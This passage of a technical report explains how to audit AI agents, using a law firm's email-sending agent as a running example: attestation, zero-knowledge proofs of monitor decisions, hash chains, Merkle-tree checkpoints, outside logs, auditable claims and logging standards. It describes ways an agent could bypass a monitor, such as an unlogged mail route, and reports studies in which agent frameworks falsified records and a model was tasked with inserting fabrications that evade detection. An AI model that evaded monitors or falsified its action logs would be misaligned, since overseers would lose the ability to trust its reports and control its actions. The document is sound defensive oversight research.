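Omega's guarantees exclude physical and side-channel attacks, and Meta's exclude collusion with its hardware suppliers. Attestation is therefore more reliable against a remote attacker or a careless administrator than against someone who can open the machine. If the law firm runs the monitor in its own server room, the client has to trust the firm not to tamper with the hardware, even though the firm is the party it wants to check.

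### Zero-knowledge proofs of execution

A zero-knowledge proof of execution can verify a program's result without relying on a trusted chip. Whoever runs a public program f on an input x and a secret s publishes the result r with a proof that r = f(x, s) for some s. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing verification, and the proof reveals nothing about s beyond what the result reveals. At the law firm, f could be the monitor, x the proposed email with the hash of the approved policy, and s the policy itself. The mail server could then refuse any email without a proof that the monitor had allowed it, while the policy's list of permitted recipients stayed secret.

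A zero-knowledge proof that the monitor ran correctly removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys, its firmware and the physical security of the machine. Any computer can produce the proof, because even one controlled by an attacker cannot produce a valid proof of a false result. The verifier must still trust the cryptographic assumptions, the software that checks proofs, and the translation of the monitor into the equations being proved. The policy may still be wrong, and an agent can still bypass the monitor by sending email through a server that doesn't require a proof. Unlike a TEE, a zero-knowledge proof alone does not hide secret data from the owner of the computer that creates it.

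Salfeld-Nebgen accepts either kind of evidence when a required fact comes from a calculation, such as the dose of a drug. The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is their overhead, because the proof has to account for every step of the computation. Jin and colleagues call them "prohibitive", while their own TEE took about a tenth of a second to produce a report. But they support that judgment with works from 2017 and 2024, which are weak evidence about the overhead in late 2026. Otsuka and colleagues mention more efficient types of proof and say that research still needs to establish the overhead of verification across large numbers of agents.

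The time needed to prove a monitor's decision depends heavily on the size of the monitor. If proving a computation took 10,000 times as long as running it, a ratio chosen only for illustration, a comparison of two addresses that runs in a microsecond would take a hundredth of a second to prove. Omega's policy check would take almost seven minutes, and a single request to its language model more than four and a half hours. At or near that ratio, a firm could prove each decision of a small rule-based monitor but not those of a model-based one.

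## What can audit records prove?

Six months after the law firm's agent emailed its summary, the client asks the firm to show that nothing else went out. Attestation may establish which monitor was running at the time, but the client also needs a record of what the agent did. Cryptography can give strong evidence of the record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry. Whether the record is complete depends mainly on who writes it and whether an action can bypass the writer.

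### How a log exposes changes

The firm could link the entries of its text file in a hash chain, using the same formula as a running measurement in attestation:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(entryᵢ))

Changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later value. But anyone who can edit the file can also recompute those values, so a chain stored only at the firm doesn't protect the client from the firm.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. The machine attaches a code to each entry, computed with a secret key Aⱼ. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the next key and cannot reverse the hash function to recover the key needed to forge entry 300. A separate, trusted machine knows A₀,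 so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey state in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no security measure can protect log entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. The method also protects an honest firm against an intruder better than it protects a client who distrusts the firm, because a dishonest firm could keep a copy of A₀ from the start.

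*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) relies on outside auditors for logs whose keeper may be dishonest from the first entry. After each entry, the logger signs a short hash that depends on the entire log so far, and the auditors collect these hashes. A signed hash held by another party is a checkpoint. If the client's auditor receives one every evening, the firm cannot change yesterday's entries without contradicting a hash it has signed.

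A chain makes it expensive to prove a single entry against a checkpoint, because the firm has to supply every later link. For the first of a million entries, that means about a million hashes of 32 bytes each, or 32 MB. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains at the root. With eight entries it has this shape:

```
                       root
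                /                \
             P                      Q
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose entry 3 records the email to the outside lawyer and the auditor holds the root as a checkpoint. The firm supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and Q. The auditor then computes

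1. h3 = H(entry 3)
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
3. P = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(P ‖ Q)

and compares the result with the checkpoint. The other seven entries stay private. Each further level of the tree doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 hashes, since 2¹⁹ = 524,288 is too few and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 is enough, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. For a log with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach compare a proof of about 800 MB from a classic hash chain with one of 3 KB from their prototype.

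An auditor can use the same tree to check whether a new checkpoint extends an old one. If the auditor received P after four entries and the root after eight, the firm supplies Q, and the auditor checks that H(P ‖ Q) equals the root. A match means the first four entries have not changed.

Crosby and Wallach warn that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Auditors also have to compare checkpoints with each other, because a dishonest logger could show the client one history and a regulator another, each internally consistent.

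In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
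| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The trees detected those changes in the test, but an operator who can also rewrite the stored tree hashes would presumably escape detection. A client can detect tampering by the firm itself only if checkpoints are kept outside the firm's control.

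The recorder added a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per event, and each event used 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. At one checkpoint per 100 events, they project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. A law firm and its client can name an auditor in their contract, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

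### Recording an action before it runs

A crash can also remove evidence. Suppose the monitor approves an email and returns its decision immediately, leaving the log entry in memory for a background task to write. If the power fails before the task writes the entry, the email has gone out but its log entry is lost. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this trade-off between making the decision wait for storage and risking the loss of evidence.

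Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt identifies the request and its log record, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether the record is durable, meaning it should survive a crash. The measurements below come from one computer running four threads.

| Mode | Receipt | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | none | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
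| Record handed to the operating system | "not durable" | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record forced to storage first | "durable" | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Forcing each record to storage makes the log over a hundred times slower, but the delay hardly matters for most agents. A language model request in the Omega prototype took about 1.67 seconds, so 16 milliseconds would add around 1%. The limit of 244 decisions per second is more restrictive, because adding threads did not raise it. At that rate, one such log could serve almost 500 agents if each acted every two seconds.

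A client who keeps a receipt can later demand the matching record and a Merkle proof that the log contains it. If the firm cannot produce them, the client has good evidence that a record is missing. But a receipt exists only for a request that reached the monitor. Beshane also does not claim to protect against an operator who replaces the code, keys and logs together, or who restores an older copy of the whole log. The signature shows that a trusted key signed the decision, but not that the policy code ran correctly. For an earlier version of the system, Beshane promised zero-knowledge proofs and reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane then removed the proofs and kept only claims that tests could support, which makes the remaining results easier to believe.

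*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which a gateway writes its evidence to an append-only store before it lets an action run. If the store is unreachable, the gateway refuses the action. Muruaga concludes that every executed action has evidence. This holds only if every action has to pass through the gateway, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway or the store. The design also makes the agent less available, since it cannot act while the log is down.

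An entry written before the action records that the email was permitted, but it does not prove that the email was sent, because the mail server might have been down. Writing the entry first means a crash can no longer leave a sent email unrecorded, though it can leave an entry for an email that was never sent. For the client's question, this is clearly the better error, and a second entry with the mail server's response can resolve it. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep separate fields for what the model proposed, what ran and what changed as a result.

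### Valid hashes over a false record

The protections so far concern changes to an entry after it is written, so they cannot help if the entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this case with aider, a coding agent whose framework records its own runs. They added a hash chain to the record and then made the framework write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced.

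The hash chain worked as designed and verified on all 28 runs, because the framework computed the hashes over the false record and nobody changed that record afterwards.

A second log exposed all 28 falsehoods. Dai and colleagues ran a separate process, outside the framework's control, at the two points that a framework cannot avoid. It logged all messages between the framework and the model, as well as every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two accounts in both directions:

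- Material in the outside log but missing from the framework's record is an omission.
- Material in the framework's record but missing from the outside log is a fabrication or a rewritten entry.

Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the framework rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The resulting records have no visible gap. Across 365 unaltered records from five frameworks, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

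None of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Language models assessed the frameworks by reading their source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

Careful reading cannot replace the missing log. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then asked three AI models and a group of volunteers to identify the altered records.

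| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models used the record to correctly name the software fault that the agent had been working on. These results suggest that a model can explain a run well without having verified the record, though an auditor could easily assume that it had done both.

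The strongest test of the outside log used 84 new runs and comparison rules fixed before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions flagged only records from which SWE-agent had dropped something. In an earlier test, with only the exceptions named in advance, the fabrication check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most were flagged because the framework never sent a run's final tool output back to the model, so that output was missing from the log of model traffic. The number flagged fell to one after the researchers extended their list of exceptions.

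They also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After a one-line change that let each logged item account for only one item in the record, it caught all 50 attempts in the next round. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only one attacking model and tasks of at most seven minutes.

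An outside log records only what crosses its boundary. In another experiment, a modified framework changed a failing test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The log of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The outside log also belongs to whoever operates the machine. To check for tampering by the operator, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log.

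A log at the mail server would matter more to the law firm than a log of model traffic, since the client's question is about emails.

### Making a claim specific enough to audit

"Nothing else went out" is too vague to check, because it gives no dates and leaves open whether a calendar invitation counts. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reads the evidence:

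- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

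The approach comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner considers whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Auditors also distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event that should have been recorded was recorded).

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example much like the law firm's. An agent summarises a case folder and emails documents, and its operator states that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires each such email to fall within a grant, which is a signed permission from the firm's authorization server. The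 grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand.

The records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The case then moves through five states of evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows any recipient | March claim undecidable |
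| B | For one email, all three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and the server shows a person's prior approval | This email met the policy |
| C | For a second email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
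| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do, but it doesn't record any emails. State B supports the strongest finding about a single email because its records come from three separate writers. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The March claim would still require an equally strong match for every other delivery.

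The confirmation in state C may be genuine, but the agent's own interface wrote it, and the policy requires a grant. In state D, a grant may well have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

State E resembles the result from *Hearsay*. The valid signature shows who signed the three entries, but not that only three emails were sent. The agent might have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log might have dropped an entry, or a person might have used the same account. A field naming the program that sent each email would show which of these happened.

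The rewritten claim is also narrower than the operator's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. It would still be true if an agent at the law firm pasted a case file into the body of an email. Writing the claim out at least lets the client see this gap.

### Two histories with the same log

In state C, a single bad email disproves the March claim, but any number of good ones may not be enough to prove it. Zhao and colleagues explain why with a small formal model. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out of this log, but the model assumes that it adds no invented ones. A second log comes from a system outside the audited party's control, for instance the mail gateway. This log is accurate for everything that passes through the gateway, and the audited party cannot change it. A *world*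 is one possible history of the period, including all its records.

A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The lemma concerns two worlds in which a sound rule reads the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. In both worlds, the rule must return "undecidable". The proof takes three steps:

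1. The rule sees only the records, which are identical, so it returns the same verdict in both worlds.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

Suppose an agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant. In a second scenario, it also sends c, which has no grant, and omits c from its log. The agent's log lists only a and b in both scenarios, so an auditor who reads nothing else cannot tell which occurred. Ten thousand valid entries would not help, because the agent could still have sent c. The auditor can tell from the gateway's log, which contains c only in the second scenario.

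A refutation doesn't have this weakness. If the records establish that the agent sent c, then c and the violation exist in every world that fits those records, and no further entry can change that. The refutation still requires one complete record, the server's log, because the violation consists of a missing grant. If that log had a gap, the grant could have been in it, as in state D.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is fairly mild here, because a firm has little reason to invent a violation of its own policy. However, *Hearsay* shows that a framework can record events that never happened.

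Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for a "supported" verdict, each by constructing a second world with the same records:

- **Coverage.** There must be evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A log that the agent does not write, at a point that every relevant action must pass, can provide it.
- **Authorization bound to the arguments.** If the policy requires a person to approve each action, the independent records must show that approval, including the recipient and the attachment. Otherwise there is a second world in which nobody approved it and the records are the same.
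- **Completeness beyond integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints over the audited party's entries cannot supply coverage, because an omitted email changes none of them.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The coverage evidence fails if an email can leave without passing through the gateway, so the auditor still has to show complete mediation. The method is also untested. To test it, Zhao and colleagues propose planting known violations in complete records, deleting parts of the evidence and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

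A firm expecting a bad verdict could benefit from losing a log, since "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle a claim. The client could decide this in advance by treating an undecidable claim as a breach of contract, but that would sometimes penalize an honest firm that lost its log to a disk failure.

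A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe. For containment, it would have to support the claim that the agent causes no effects outside a stated set. A year of clean logs from the agent's own framework is very weak evidence for this, because the logs would look the same if the agent had caused effects that the framework didn't record. Complete gateway logs are much better evidence about that year, but a safety case usually has to cover future use as well. For that, the developer would also need proofs about the enforcement layer, an inventory of the routes by which the agent can cause effects, and attestation that the same controls are still running.

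### Logging duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues report that an amending regulation of July 2026 changed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Many agents may fall outside the duty, because whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

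The article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection either. An operator could apparently satisfy the wording with a log that the agent's own framework writes. In *Hearsay*, that kind of log passed verification on all 28 falsified runs.

Standards may add detail. In September 2026, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. An IETF working group had also published a draft on identity and authorization for agents. Zhao and colleagues point out both strengths and gaps in it:

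- It requires tamper-evident audit records.
- It states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".
- Its minimum log fields include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still be useless for the client's question.

The draft creates no legal duty. Another IETF proposal, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), addresses whether the record of an agent's actions matches what it did. It is also a work in progress and expires on 19 November 2026.

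The addition to standards most relevant to completeness comes from Zhao and colleagues, who suggest requiring each deployment to name a second system to record every class of consequential action, and to compare the two sets of records routinely. The law firm's mail server is already such a system.

### Privacy, retention and approvals

A complete record of an agent's work can contain every document the agent read and every message it wrote. For a law firm, this creates another copy of its most confidential material, and an outside auditor may need access to it.

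Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the exposure by keeping only hashes and basic details in the log and storing the content separately in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so the firm can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But the system derives these keys from a shared key for each batch, so a court that compels the firm to hand over the batch key can read the whole batch.

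Beshane warns that hashing does not keep a value confidential if it has few possibilities. If a log entry contains the hash of either "settle" or "fight", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The same attack works on a recipient's address, given a list of likely recipients. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this attack, but the firm would then have to store the random values for the auditor.

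For privacy reasons, the firm may have to delete data that an audit would need. If the content is encrypted, the firm can destroy the keys and keep the hashes, so auditors can still verify the log. It must also destroy the batch key, which can recreate the other keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data-protection law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining details reveal. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that the logger can delete the old entries themselves under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

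Either way, the auditor loses evidence. After the firm destroys the keys, the auditor can use the hashes to confirm that an entry existed, but not to find out which recipient it named. A firm therefore has to decide which claims it may need to support, and for how long, before setting deletion dates. Zhao and colleagues advise that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the March claim, those would include the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, but not the text of the email.

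In state B, the server's log shows that somebody using a named account approved a particular recipient and attachment. It does not show whether that person opened the attachment or understood what it disclosed, and better cryptography cannot make a record of approval show this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

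Asking for more approvals could make this worse, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after approving many routine ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting a person approve a defined batch at once, such as sending several named documents to one recipient. An auditor can still check every email against that approval.

The firm could also record what the approver saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the text of the approval request with the decision, which would at least reveal whether the request hid the recipient. To learn whether its staff read the requests, the firm would have to test them, for instance by including an email they should refuse and counting how many of them refuse it.
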